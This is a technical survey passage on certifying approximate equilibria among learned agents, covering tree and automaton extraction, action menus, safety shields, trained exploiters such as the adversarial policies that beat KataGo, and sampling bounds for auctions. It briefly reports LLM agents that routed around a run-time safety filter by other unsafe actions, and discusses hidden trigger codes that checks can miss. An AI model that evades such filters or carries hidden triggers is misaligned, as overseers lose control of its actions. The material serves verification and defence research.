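### Replacing the network with an automaton or a decision tree

One way to make a trained agent finite is to copy its behaviour into a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the current observation, such as whether the offer is above 20, and ends at an action. To build the tree, an engineer records what the network does and fits a tree to the records. The tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to situations that the records do not cover. The engineer therefore lets the tree act, adds the network's choice in each new situation to the records,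 and fits the tree again.

If the agent needs memory, the engineer can extract a finite automaton instead. The procedure feeds many histories to the network and merges two histories into one memory state if the network reacts the same way to every continuation tried. Because the procedure tests only some continuations, it will almost certainly miss a change in behaviour triggered by one particular 50-bit message and produce an automaton that ignores that message.

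What a check of the copy proves depends on whether the owner deploys the tree or the network. If the owner deploys the network but checks only the tree, the difference between them has to be bounded. By the earlier bound for updated policies, using the network instead of the tree adds at most 2Hd to any player's deviation gain, where d is the distance between the two. But if both are deterministic, a single disagreement anywhere makes d equal to 1, and the bound is useless.

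A better bound uses the probability of reaching a disagreement. Let p be the highest probability with which any player, by deviating alone, can reach a situation where the tree and the network act differently. Until that happens, play is identical under both, so each expected payoff changes by at most p and each deviation gain by at most 2p. With p = 0.01, a tree that passes with ε = 0.03 gives a guarantee of 0.05 for the network. Agreement in 99.9% of ordinary test situations does not show that p is this low, because a deviating player may be able to steer towards the remaining 0.1%.

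If the owner deploys the tree itself, the check applies exactly, with no error to bound. The check also limits how much performance the owner can lose by replacing the network with the tree. Going back to the network is one of the deviations it covers, so if the tree passes with ε = 0.03, the network could earn at most 0.03 more against the same opponents. This holds only if the model includes everything the network can observe and do. For example, a network that uses the tone of a message could beat a tree that uses only the price, and the check would miss this if the model left out tone.

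### A fixed menu of moves

Another way is to keep the network but restrict its inputs and outputs. Suppose a platform lets two language-model agents negotiate only by choosing from ten options, such as "offer 20" or "accept", and shows each agent nothing but the list of earlier choices. There are 11,111 possible lists of up to four choices. The operator can run the model on each list and record its probability for every option in a table. The table describes the policy completely, so an ordinary equilibrium check can use it.

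There are already about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ possible lists of up to ten choices. The operator can avoid this growth by showing the agent a short summary instead of the full list. If the summary contains the current offer (ten possible values), the round number (up to 20) and whether the other side has broken an agreement, there are only 400 possible prompts. After a model update, the operator can rebuild the table with 400 more calls, which takes far less work than proving that the old and new models behave alike in every conversation.

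If the model's provider returns only sampled answers, not probabilities, we have to estimate the table's entries by repeated sampling. Even with two options, estimating the probabilities to within 0.01 takes about 9,600 samples for each prompt, or 3.84 million calls for all 400.

The approach works only if the menu is the only channel. The platform has to write the prompts itself and discard any free text. An agent that can also search the web or keep private notes has inputs that the table does not cover. The menu also limits deviations, since if an owner installs a new agent, that agent can still send only the ten options. These restrictions make the agents less flexible. For example, an agent that can only name prices cannot offer a longer contract in return for a discount.

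### Filtering actions at run time

A shield blocks unsafe actions before an agent takes them. It is computed from a finite model of the environment, and the network can choose any action that remains. The safety proof covers every choice the shield permits, so it does not require analysing the network.

With several agents, whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what the others do. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. A central shield can block exactly that combination. If each agent has its own shield, without information about the other agent's choice, each shield has to block 1 because the other agent might also choose it. Only (0, 0) remains, even if the team would earn most from (1, 0).

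*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) recovers the lost combination with a contract that assigns each agent its own obligation. Together, the obligations must imply the overall safety requirement. For example, if agent 2's obligation is to always choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

Each agent's shield relies on the other agents keeping their obligations, which could make the argument circular. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by certifying the whole contract at once. They turn each obligation into an automaton that detects violations, and combine the automata with the states of the environment. They then repeatedly remove any combined state where an obligation is already broken, or where they cannot give every agent a non-empty list of permitted actions such that every combination of those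 actions leads to a remaining state. If the initial state remains when no more states can be removed, the contract passes, and the lists become the agents' shields.

Before training, the algorithm builds a library of contracts that pass. During training, it tries them in blocks of episodes and increasingly uses those under which the team has recently earned the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so every training episode is safe too. If some contract in the library permits the best safe policy, the best policy available under the library is optimal, but Adalat and colleagues do not prove that training will find it.

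They tested the method in six cooperative environments with 15 variants of learning algorithms. Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contract shields earned more reward, approaching that of a shielded learner that controls all the agents centrally. In three environments, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the full safety requirement. One of these was Pressure Plate, in which two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always be able to get back through the doors. The contract requires the two holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal. Without it, a holder might leave, so the runner's shield keeps the runner away from the doors.

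These guarantees require a finite model that captures everything relevant to safety, and each agent must be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes.

### What a shield does to incentives

Adalat and colleagues study agents that share one team reward. With separate owners, the contract that is best for the team may leave one owner with nothing. Suppose two delivery robots share a narrow passage, and the contract obliges robot 2 always to wait. Robot 1 enters at random in half of the steps. Robot 2 would earn 1 by entering an empty passage and lose only 0.2 in a collision, although the collision would cost robot 1's owner far more. By entering at every step, robot 2 would gain an average of

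$$0.5\times1-0.5\times0.2=0.4$$

per step. Whether this counts as a deviation gain depends on who controls the shield. If the platform runs it, entering is not an available action and the gain is zero. If the shield is part of robot 2's own software, its owner can remove it, and an equilibrium check has to include the blocked action.

Even a shield that nobody can remove doesn't change the incentives among the actions it permits. In the pricing game, a shield that blocks sales below cost does not eliminate the one-round gain of 8 from undercutting. Shields can also block actions that keep a profile stable. If cooperation depends on the threat to stop supplying a partner who cheats, a shield that forbids refusing orders makes cheating profitable.

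A tight shield can, however, bound the deviation gain without any analysis of the networks. For each player i, the checker computes the highest payoff i could get by deviating while the others choose any actions their shields permit, and the lowest payoff i could get while everyone stays within their shields. Both are decision problems on the finite model, and

$$g_i\ \le\ \max_{\text{others shielded}}u_i\;-\;\min_{\text{all shielded}}u_i$$

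Suppose the good is worth 50 to the buyer, a procurement agent, and costs the seller, a sales agent, nothing. One shield limits the seller to prices from 20 to 22, and another makes the buyer accept any price up to 22 and refuse higher ones. Whatever price the seller's network picks within its shield, the buyer gets between 28 and 30 and the seller between 20 and 22. A seller that escapes its shield and asks for more sells nothing. Neither side can therefore gain more than 2 by deviating alone, however the networks work inside. If the platform enforces the buyer's shield, the threat to refuse high prices is also credible, because the buyer cannot accept them.

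### Model checking for language-model agents

Researchers have applied these ideas to language-model agents only on a small scale. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. It classifies four as model checking, all of which check a plan before the agent carries it out. Only one of the 38, ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model to forecast violations while the agent runs. These counts may be somewhat low, since a later repeat of the search found ten eligible studies that the original had missed.

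The review treats verification as deciding whether an agent's plan satisfies a safety property. Its classification has no category for equilibrium checks, which must compare payoffs across everything a player could do. Most of the methods that work before execution also need a predefined finite workflow, which confines the agent much as a fixed menu does.

Run-time filters are the most mature approach, but they usually check only one or a few steps ahead. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which a filter stopped 94% of the unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions with tools, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. A shield like that of Adalat and colleagues avoids one cause of such failures by permitting only actions after which safety can still be maintained. But it needs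 a finite model of the whole environment, which is hard to build for an agent with open-ended tools. Dantas and colleagues caution that the transaction result comes from a single study, and they rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very weak.

Translating requirements into formal language is another obstacle. On one benchmark, language models wrote planning models from ordinary descriptions, and only 25% to 34% of these had the right meaning, though far more may look correct. A game model also needs transition probabilities and each owner's payoffs. If a translation gets any of these wrong, the checker will compute the deviation gains correctly for a game that differs from the intended one.

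## Searching for a profitable deviation by training one

When the agents' policies cannot be reduced to a finite list of decisions, an operator can still look for profitable deviations by experiment. The operator freezes every agent except one and trains that one against them with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. If the trained agent, called an exploiter, earns more than the agent it replaced, the original policies were not an equilibrium.

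With the other policies fixed, the exploiter faces the same single-player problem as in the exact check, and an optimal solution would be an exact best response. Training rarely finds the optimum in a large game, so it usually produces an approximate best response, a strong deviation that nobody has proved to be the best.

### What the measured gain proves

Suppose training gives player i the strategy σ̂ᵢ. Its measured gain is

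$$\hat g_i(\sigma)=u_i(\sigma_{-i},\hat\sigma_i)-u_i(\sigma)\;\le\;g_i(\sigma)$$

The inequality holds because the deviation gain gᵢ is the supremum over all strategies, and σ̂ᵢ is one of them. A measured gain of 0.2 therefore rules out an ε-equilibrium for every ε below 0.2. A measured gain of zero or less leaves open whether a profitable deviation exists, since training may have missed one.

Researchers often combine the players' gains into one number. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use

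$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i(\sigma),\qquad \text{exploitability}(\sigma)=\frac{\text{NashConv}(\sigma)}{n}$$

Adalat and colleagues instead define exploitability as the largest gain, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. If one of three players can gain 0.3 and the others nothing, exploitability is 0.1 when defined as the average gain and 0.3 when defined as the largest. A profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when the largest gain is at most ε. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs from following the profile cancel, so NashConv is the total payoff of the two best responses. Replacing exact best responses with trained ones gives a lower bound on NashConv.

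Even a successful search needs confirmation on new games, because training usually saves many versions of the exploiter and picking the one with the best test score tends to overstate its win rate. Suppose 100 versions each have a true win rate of 50%, no better than the original agent, and each plays 100 test games. The best will typically appear to win about 62%. Testing only the chosen version on new games removes this bias.

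The exploiter also has to maximise its own owner's payoff. In a zero-sum game this is the same as minimising the opponent's payoff, but a procurement agent that learns to minimise a seller's revenue could do so by refusing every deal, which would not show whether its owner can gain by deviating.

### Search with a learned value function

Before the work of Timbers and colleagues, poker researchers often used a method called local best response, which looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position with a hand-written rule. Its results depended heavily on the set-up. Against one fixed no-limit poker policy, it ranged from losing 867 thousandths of a big blind per hand to winning 46, depending on which bets it considered. Both figures are valid lower bounds on what the best possible opponent could win, but only the positive one is evidence of a weakness in the policy.

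Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network. To choose a move, their exploiter runs many simulations, each with three steps:

1. Use the frozen opponent's policy and Bayes' rule to work out how likely each hidden situation is, such as each hand the opponent could hold, and sample one.
2. Play forward from there, balancing promising moves against moves the search has rarely tried, and taking the opponent's moves from its actual policy.
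3. On reaching a position that is new to the search, stop and use the network's estimate of the final payoff.

The exploiter then picks its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. After each game, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the final result, which makes later searches stronger.

The first step requires a list of hidden situations short enough to store, which is feasible for poker hands but not for a language model's private notes. Knowing the opponent's exact policy makes the search stronger, but an approximation is enough. The final score is still a valid lower bound if it comes from games against the real opponent.

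The researchers tested the method against opponents for which they knew, or could reasonably assume, the value of an exact best response. Against an opponent that moves at random, the exploiter achieved at least 95% of that value in 11 of 12 games. The exception was two-player limit Texas hold'em, where it achieved 90%, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a no-limit player that always raises, it achieved 77%, though this is probably an underestimate because the researchers had to use an upper bound in place of the exact value.

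As Timbers and colleagues acknowledge, these opponents behave the same way in every situation, so the tests provide little evidence about weaknesses that appear only in rare positions. The searches also took a lot of computing power, with each experiment using roughly 128 specialised chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

The method's best-known target was a replica of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the exploiter won 90% of games when the replica moved without searching ahead, and 65% when it used 800 search steps per move. They estimate that with that much search, the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional. A copy of the replica would win half its games against the original, so deviating could raise the probability of winning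 by at least 0.40 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

### One exploiter among seven players

Exploiters have also succeeded in games with more than two players. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, studied the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. Seven players command armies on a map of Europe and move simultaneously. The researchers put one exploiter against six copies of a trained agent. A seventh copy in its place would win about 14% of the time, but the strongest exploiters won 48%.

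The seven players have at least 10²¹ legal combinations of orders per turn, so the exploiter samples some candidate orders for itself and a few sets of orders that the other players might give. A value network scores each candidate against those sets, and the exploiter plays the best one. The table shows how much two versions of this exploiter gained against one of the agents. One used a value network from a separate training run and took its candidates from a model of human play. The other used the agent's own value network and also drew candidates from the agent's policy.

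| Sampled sets of opponents' orders | Gain with a separate value network | Gain with the agent's own network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.251 |
| 4 | 0.129 | 0.341 |

The margin of error on the smallest figure is 0.009, so an operator who ran only the weakest exploiter would have found no clear gain, even though the same agent had a deviation gain of at least about 0.34.

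The gain also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a network picks among its options. The agents were hardest to exploit at a temperature of 0.5 and easier to exploit at lower temperatures, where their play was more predictable. Temperature is therefore part of the policy, and changing it makes earlier search results out of date.

Anthony and colleagues warn against treating low exploitability as a sign of skill. Seven agents could follow a fixed list of moves and unite against anyone who departs from it. They would be hard to exploit but might play badly against anyone else. An operator who only wants to know whether an owner has a reason to switch would still count this arrangement as stable.

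### Superhuman programs with large deviation gains

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their exploiter could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started with a random network and would have lost every game against the finished program, so they trained it first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones as it improved.

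The first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when they repeated the training, the new exploiter found an unrelated weakness: it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

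Both exploiters lose to human amateurs, so they did not win by being better at Go. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The researchers themselves trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different network architecture. New exploiters beat all three. The table gives some results from both papers, with the gain measured against the 50% that a copy of the frozen program would win.

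| Frozen program | Its search steps per move | Exploiter's win rate | Gain | Exploiter's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 99.9% | 0.499 | 0.13% |
| KataGo with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 0.457 | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% | 0.41 | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 0.31 | under 5% |
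| The same program, different exploiter | 65,536 | 42% | none | 26% |

The researchers estimate that 64 search steps were enough to make the December 2023 version superhuman. The program with the new architecture lost 78% of its games to an exploiter even when it used 65,536 steps.

The exploiter in the last row does not refute equilibrium, because an owner who switched to it would win less often than with a copy of KataGo. Its 42% win rate would still worry anyone who relies on the program, because a player that exploits one blind spot should not win that often. More search also helped the original KataGo, but the ring exploiter still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a home computer.

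These results show that a long record of wins against strong opponents is poor evidence of a small deviation gain. Other strong agents may not have such weaknesses, since these programs learned by playing against themselves and nobody had designed the original KataGo to resist exploitation.

### Testing exploiters where the answer is known

More recent work computes best responses exactly where it can. *NashDreamer* (2026) runs a trained network at every decision point of a small game, stores the action probabilities in a table, and finds the best responses by backward induction. *NashPG* (2025) does the same for Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature poker games. For larger games, it trains a new exploiter for 10,000 updates against each saved version of the policy, and also plays policies directly against each other.

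Knowing a game's exact equilibrium also makes it possible to test the exploiter itself. In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, whose chapter on two-player games draws on a 2022 paper, Ding (2026) trained exploiters against the exact equilibria of two randomly generated games. The largest possible gain was zero, but the exploiters scored −0.027 in a game with three states and −0.082 in one with six. In the six-state game, exploiters trained against policies from two of Ding's training methods scored 0.017 and 0.071. These scores differ by 0.054, which is less than the exploiter's shortfall of 0.082 against the exact equilibrium, so they don't reliably show which policy is closer to equilibrium.

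The shortfall can be much larger in complex games. In the Atari game Boxing, an exploiter scored −90 against a policy trained with Ding's Nash-DQN method. The game is symmetric, so an exploiter that copied its opponent would score 0 on average, which means this one fell at least 90 points short of a best response. Ding takes such negative scores as evidence that the policies cannot be exploited, but this score does not show how much a good exploiter would gain.

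The same test showed that other policies were exploitable. Ordinary self-play sometimes produced a boxer that stayed in a corner, which works well against opponents that never learn to reach it. An exploiter that learned to reach the boxer scored 99 against it.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) tests an agent trained to exploit weak poker players. Against a computed equilibrium of Leduc poker, the agent came close to, but did not reach, the equilibrium value of zero. This shows that it had not become a weak player itself, which would make it less useful as an exploiter.

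However, a good result against an equilibrium does not show that an exploiter can find weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy earns 0 on average against an opponent that plays each move a third of the time. An exploiter that always plays rock would match the exact answer against that opponent, but it would miss the possible gain against one that plays paper too often. An exploiter therefore also needs to be tested against opponents with known weaknesses.

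### Making a failed search more informative

An operator can create such opponents by planting weaknesses in copies of the frozen agents. If the exploiter finds all of 20 planted weaknesses, the operator can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of weaknesses of that kind. The operator should also vary how hard the planted weaknesses are to find, to learn roughly where the search stops working. For example, suppose an agent grants any request that contains a secret code, and the exploiter sends a million random messages. The exploiter is almost certain to find a 10-bit code, but has about a 61% chance of finding a 20-bit code and only a 0.1% chance of finding a 30-bit one. Natural weaknesses may differ from the ones the operator thought to plant.

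Running several searches with different algorithms and starting points also helps, because the highest confirmed gain is still a valid lower bound. An exploiter that starts as a copy of the agent it replaces begins with a gain of zero, so the search could not end with a result like −90 if the operator kept the best version. But this exploiter may only learn to play slightly better in the usual way. Wang and colleagues started from a random network partly to encourage a search for unusual weaknesses. An operator with access to the agent's weights can try both starting points.

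Plotting the gain against training compute shows whether the exploiter was still improving when training stopped. In Ding's experiments, a Nash-DQN policy for the basketball game Double Dunk looked safe after an exploiter had trained for 10,000 games, but not after 50,000. A flat curve is more reassuring, although the exploiter may just be stuck. One of Tseng and colleagues' exploiters stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it was winning 4% of games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps. Another exploiter won 42% against the same program using 16 times as many steps.

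Information about the opponent can matter as much as the exploiter's budget. Wang and colleagues' first exploiter played against a version of KataGo that used eight search steps per move. It won 15% of games when it modeled KataGo as moving without search, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. An operator can usually give an exploiter more access than an outsider would have, including the opponent's weights, which can be used to calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output. If an exploiter with this access finds no profitable deviation, that is stronger evidence that none exists than if it had failed without the access.

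With language models, the computation needed for each game may limit the search. The pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues had 300 periods per run, so training an exploiter for 10,000 runs against one frozen pricing agent would take three million calls to the model. Training mostly against a fast imitation of the agent, then measuring the gain against the real one, would take fewer calls. This can miss weaknesses that the imitation lacks, but any gain confirmed against the real agent is genuine.

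### Restarting from off-path histories

An exploiter that always starts from the initial state maximises its payoff from there, so it tests only the Nash condition. In profile C of the channel game, user 2 makes a mistake only after a first step in which neither user sends. The frozen user 1 always sends, so an exploiter in user 2's place never encounters that situation, and its measured gain will be zero however long it trains.

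To test subgame perfection, the operator has to start some games from off-path histories. For a history h, the measured gain is

$$\hat g_i(\sigma\mid h)=u_i(\sigma_{-i},\hat\sigma_i\mid h)-u_i(\sigma\mid h)\;\le\;g_i(\sigma\mid h)$$

If the operator makes both users wait in the first step of profile C and then starts training, user 2's exploiter quickly learns to send and gains 0.4.

If the agents have memory, the operator must put the environment into the right state and also have each frozen agent process the whole history, so that its memory contains what it would in a real game. A simple way to do this is to override some of the agents' actions for a few steps and then return control to them. This also reaches rare histories much faster than ordinary noise does. If the operator overrides five decisions and picks among ten actions at random, a history that needs five particular departures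 occurs about once in 100,000 games, compared with at most once in ten billion under 1% noise.

The operator can also train a second network to choose the overrides, rewarding it for the gain the exploiter then finds. This directs the search towards histories where the policies are weak, which random overrides may miss.

For a single history, the operator can run the one-step test by simulation, without training anything. With ten actions and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 96,000 games. In practice, such tests cover only a sample of histories, and they can miss gains that are small at each step but add up. A trained exploiter can find these gains because it can change many actions in the same game.

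### Training against an exploiter

Once an exploiter can measure the gain, a natural next step is to train the agents to reduce it. This is harder than ordinary training because, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out, exploitability is neither convex nor differentiable. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If one player chooses heads with probability p and the other chooses heads or tails with equal probability, NashConv is |2p − 1|. This function is not differentiable at the equilibrium, p = 0.5, because the best response switches there from one action to the other.

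One approach is to train the agents to lower the measured gain while training a group of exploiters to raise it. Ding's second method, Nash-DQN-Exploiter, trains a single exploiter alongside the main agent and uses a separate, newly trained exploiter for the final test. Training alongside an exploiter did not always help. In Boxing, the new exploiter scored 28 against the resulting policy.

The final test needs a different exploiter because the measured gain can fall for two reasons:

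$$\hat g_i=g_i-(g_i-\hat g_i)$$

If the estimated gain ĝᵢ falls, the true gain gᵢ may have fallen, or the amount the exploiter misses, gᵢ − ĝᵢ, may have grown. Training rewards both equally. An agent that learns to avoid the few situations its exploiter can take advantage of will look more stable even if the true gain is unchanged.

Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence show that this can be misleading. With enough search, the final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the exploiters it had trained against. A new exploiter that had never played any of the intermediate versions won 81% of games against it. Some of those versions had seemed unusually robust, but the last exploiter in the series beat them all. The researchers concluded that the earlier exploiters had got stuck in training.

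An exploiter is no longer an independent test once the developer has trained the agent on its games. A developer with limited compute may still reuse old exploiters as the final test, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' exploiters to the training data. By May, KataGo had trained on those attacks, but a different exploiter won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

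## Bounding the gain from every deviation by sampling and partial search

A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on the deviation gain, because a better exploiter may exist. To certify an ε-equilibrium, an operator needs an upper bound that also covers untried deviations. Sampling can provide one if a finite list of deviations can represent all the others, or if a player's possible earnings in unexplored parts of the game are bounded.

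### A finite list of deviations

Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that player i has only K strategies, including its current one. The operator plays N independent episodes with each strategy and averages the payoffs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any one average is wrong by more than t is at most 2exp(−2Nt²). The probability that at least one of the K averages is wrong by more than t is then at most K times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk δ and solving for N gives

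$$N=\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

For 1,000 strategies, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, N is about 53,000 episodes per strategy, or 53 million in total. The estimated payoffs from following and from deviating can each be off by 0.01, so if the largest measured gain is 0.03, the true gain from deviating is at most 0.05.

A longer list of strategies barely changes the number of episodes each one needs. A million strategies need about 87,500 episodes each, but the total is then 87.5 billion.

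The real difficulty is how fast the list grows. Suppose a player sees m binary observations and then picks one of two actions. A deterministic deviation assigns an action to each of the 2ᵐ possible patterns of observations, so there are

$$2^{2^m}$$

such deviations. With ten observations, that is about 10³⁰⁸. Even if one set of episodes could somehow test all of them, the formula would require 3.6 million episodes for m = 10 and 3.6 billion for m = 20, because ln K grows with 2ᵐ. Each pattern may need its own action, and the best action for one pattern reveals nothing about the best action for another.

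The one-step principle shortens the list of deviations to test when the game and the agents' memories have few combined states. With 100 combined states, ten steps and three actions, each player has 3,000 one-step choices to test. An operator who can start the game in any state needs about 58,000 episodes per choice, or 175 million in total, to estimate every value to within 0.01. Each estimated one-step gain can then be off by 0.02, which can add up to 0.2 over ten steps. Reducing the total error to 0.02 takes 100 times as many episodes. Because the test covers every state, it checks for subgame perfection. It is impractical for a neural policy whose memory has 10³⁰⁸ possible states.

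### Learned bidding strategies in auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, the operator can test every deviation by player i with one set of samples. The rivals bid without seeing player i's bid, so the operator can calculate from a record of their bids what any other bid by player i would have earned.

Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, turn this into an upper bound on the deviation gain. In the simplest version of their model, each bidder privately knows its valuation θ, which is what the item is worth to it, and its strategy turns θ into a bid b. In a first-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so a bidder earns θ − b if it wins and 0 if it loses.

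The method uses N records of the rivals' bids and a grid of valuations and alternative bids. For each valuation on the grid, it finds the highest average payoff among the alternative bids and subtracts the average payoff of the strategy's own bid. The largest difference is the measured gain. It can be too low because the records are only a sample and the grid leaves out most valuations and bids.

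#### What the sample can hide

There are infinitely many combinations of valuation and bid, so the union bound no longer works. Pieroth and Sandholm replace it with a result from learning theory that depends on the pseudo-dimension d, a measure of how varied a family of functions is. With n bidders and payoffs between −1 and 1, the sampling error is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}$$

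Here d roughly takes the place of ln K for a finite list. It is small for a single-item auction because the payoff follows a simple rule. The payoff changes steadily with the bid, except where the bidder switches between losing and winning.

#### What the grid can hide

A grid can miss a good bid because payoffs jump when a bid passes a rival's. Suppose a rival always bids 0.505, the item is worth 0.55 to player i, and the grid contains only multiples of 0.1. A bid of 0.5 loses, and a bid of 0.6 wins but costs more than the item is worth. The grid misses bids just above 0.505, which would earn almost 0.045.

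To limit such misses, Pieroth and Sandholm use a property called dispersion. Each record defines player i's payoff as a function of its own bid, with a jump at the rivals' highest bid. A set of N such functions is (w, v)-dispersed if, within distance w of any bid, at most v of them jump. If each function changes by at most L per unit of bid between its jumps, then moving a bid by w changes the average payoff by at most

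$$D(w)=\Big(1-\frac{v}{N}\Big)Lw+\frac{2v}{N}$$

For example, if w is 0.005, L is 1, and at most 200 of 10,000 functions jump near any bid, the average changes by at most about 0.045. The full bound is the sum of the measured gain, the sampling error, and 3D(w) + D(λw), where λ is the steepest rate at which player i's bid rises with its valuation. The number of jumps v has to be recalculated for the distance λw.

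#### Conditions on the strategies

Jumps are well spread only if the rivals' bids are well spread. To guarantee this, Pieroth and Sandholm require the valuations to have a bounded probability density, so that no narrow range is too likely. They also require the strategies to be smooth and bi-Lipschitz, so that bids change neither too fast nor too slowly as the valuation changes.

If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a rival bids half its valuation, its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, with a density of 2. If the rival instead bids the square of its valuation, its bids bunch up near 0 and their density has no upper limit. A bidder whose budget caps its bids also violates the condition, because many valuations then lead to the same bid. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some strategies that violate them still produce well-spread bids.

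The guarantees can require a lot of data. For example, if two bidders with uniformly distributed valuations each bid half their valuation, they are playing the exact equilibrium of the first-price auction. With a million records, a grid step of 0.001, 95% confidence and an illustrative pseudo-dimension of 5, the bound adds about 0.22 to the measured gain. With 100 million records and a step of 0.0001, it adds about 0.024.

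About three quarters of the 0.22 comes from a worst-case estimate of the number of jumps. In a single-item auction, the operator can avoid this estimate by counting the jumps in its own records, since D(w) concerns only those records. With a million records and a step of 0.0001, the total error would then be about 0.06.

#### Related valuations and larger auctions

The records must be drawn independently from the distribution the bidders will face in use. If the bidders' valuations are also independent of each other, the bound holds separately for every valuation a bidder might have. This is stronger than a bound on the deviation gain before the bidder learns its valuation.

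Valuations are often related, for instance when two companies estimate the oil in the same field. A high estimate suggests that the rival's estimate is high too, so the distribution of rival bids depends on the bidder's own valuation. Because no exact valuation appears twice in the data, Pieroth and Sandholm group similar valuations and add an error term for how much the distribution of rival bids varies within a group, measured by total variation distance. They acknowledge that this distance is hard to calculate in general. The bound holds only on average over the bidder's own valuations.

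The method also covers auctions of several items, but when bidders can bid on any combination, the guarantees weaken quickly as the number of items grows. The bound on the pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to the number of items times the number of bundles, and ten items form 1,024 bundles. For several identical units, the bound grows only slightly faster than the number of units.

The operator needs the network's bids and limits on how fast they change, but does not need to inspect the network's internals. For a network with a single input, finding those limits is a small verification problem. With them, the result covers every alternative bidding rule, unlike a failed search by an exploiter.

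### Why the method does not extend directly to long games

In a long game, the other agents react to a deviation. A record of a negotiation in which the procurement agent offered 26 does not show how the sales agent would have responded to an offer of 10, so the operator has to run the agents again for each deviation. Each later decision also multiplies the number of possible strategies, so that number again grows exponentially.

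The smoothness conditions are also harder to meet for messages than for bids. Bids are numbers, and slightly different bids usually lead to slightly different payments. But changing one word of a message may completely change a language model's reply, and messages have no natural grid on which nearby points behave alike.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game to show how little records of equilibrium play can reveal. In the first state, player 2 chooses between a harmless second state and a third state, where the two play a version of matching pennies. Player 1 wins in the third state on average if it randomises correctly, so in equilibrium player 2 never goes there, and the records don't show how player 1 would play. But if player 1 is predictable there, player 2 can gain by choosing the third state.

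Freihaut and colleagues study imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying recorded play. They prove that if the records omit states like the third one, no algorithm can reliably learn an approximate equilibrium from them, however many there are. The same example shows that ordinary logs cannot certify an equilibrium, because they would look identical whether or not player 1 randomises correctly in the third state.

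The problem becomes solvable if the learner can query the expert for its action in any state the learner reaches. Freihaut and colleagues give an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games whose number of queries grows with 1/ε², the best possible rate. But the bound on queries also grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the cubes of the numbers of states and actions. For ten steps, 100 states, three actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶ queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. Access to the agents themselves is therefore more useful to an operator than their logs alone.

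### Auctions with several stages

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, verify learned strategies in games with a few stages. They use self-play to train neural networks to bid, for instance in auctions that sell identical items one after another. Bidders see earlier prices before they bid again, so an early bid can affect how the others bid later.

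Their verifier divides each stage's signals and actions into a grid, usually with 64 levels. It simulates about two million games and builds a tree from them in which the deviating player can respond to each signal only as precisely as the grid allows. It then finds the deviation with the highest average payoff in this tree.

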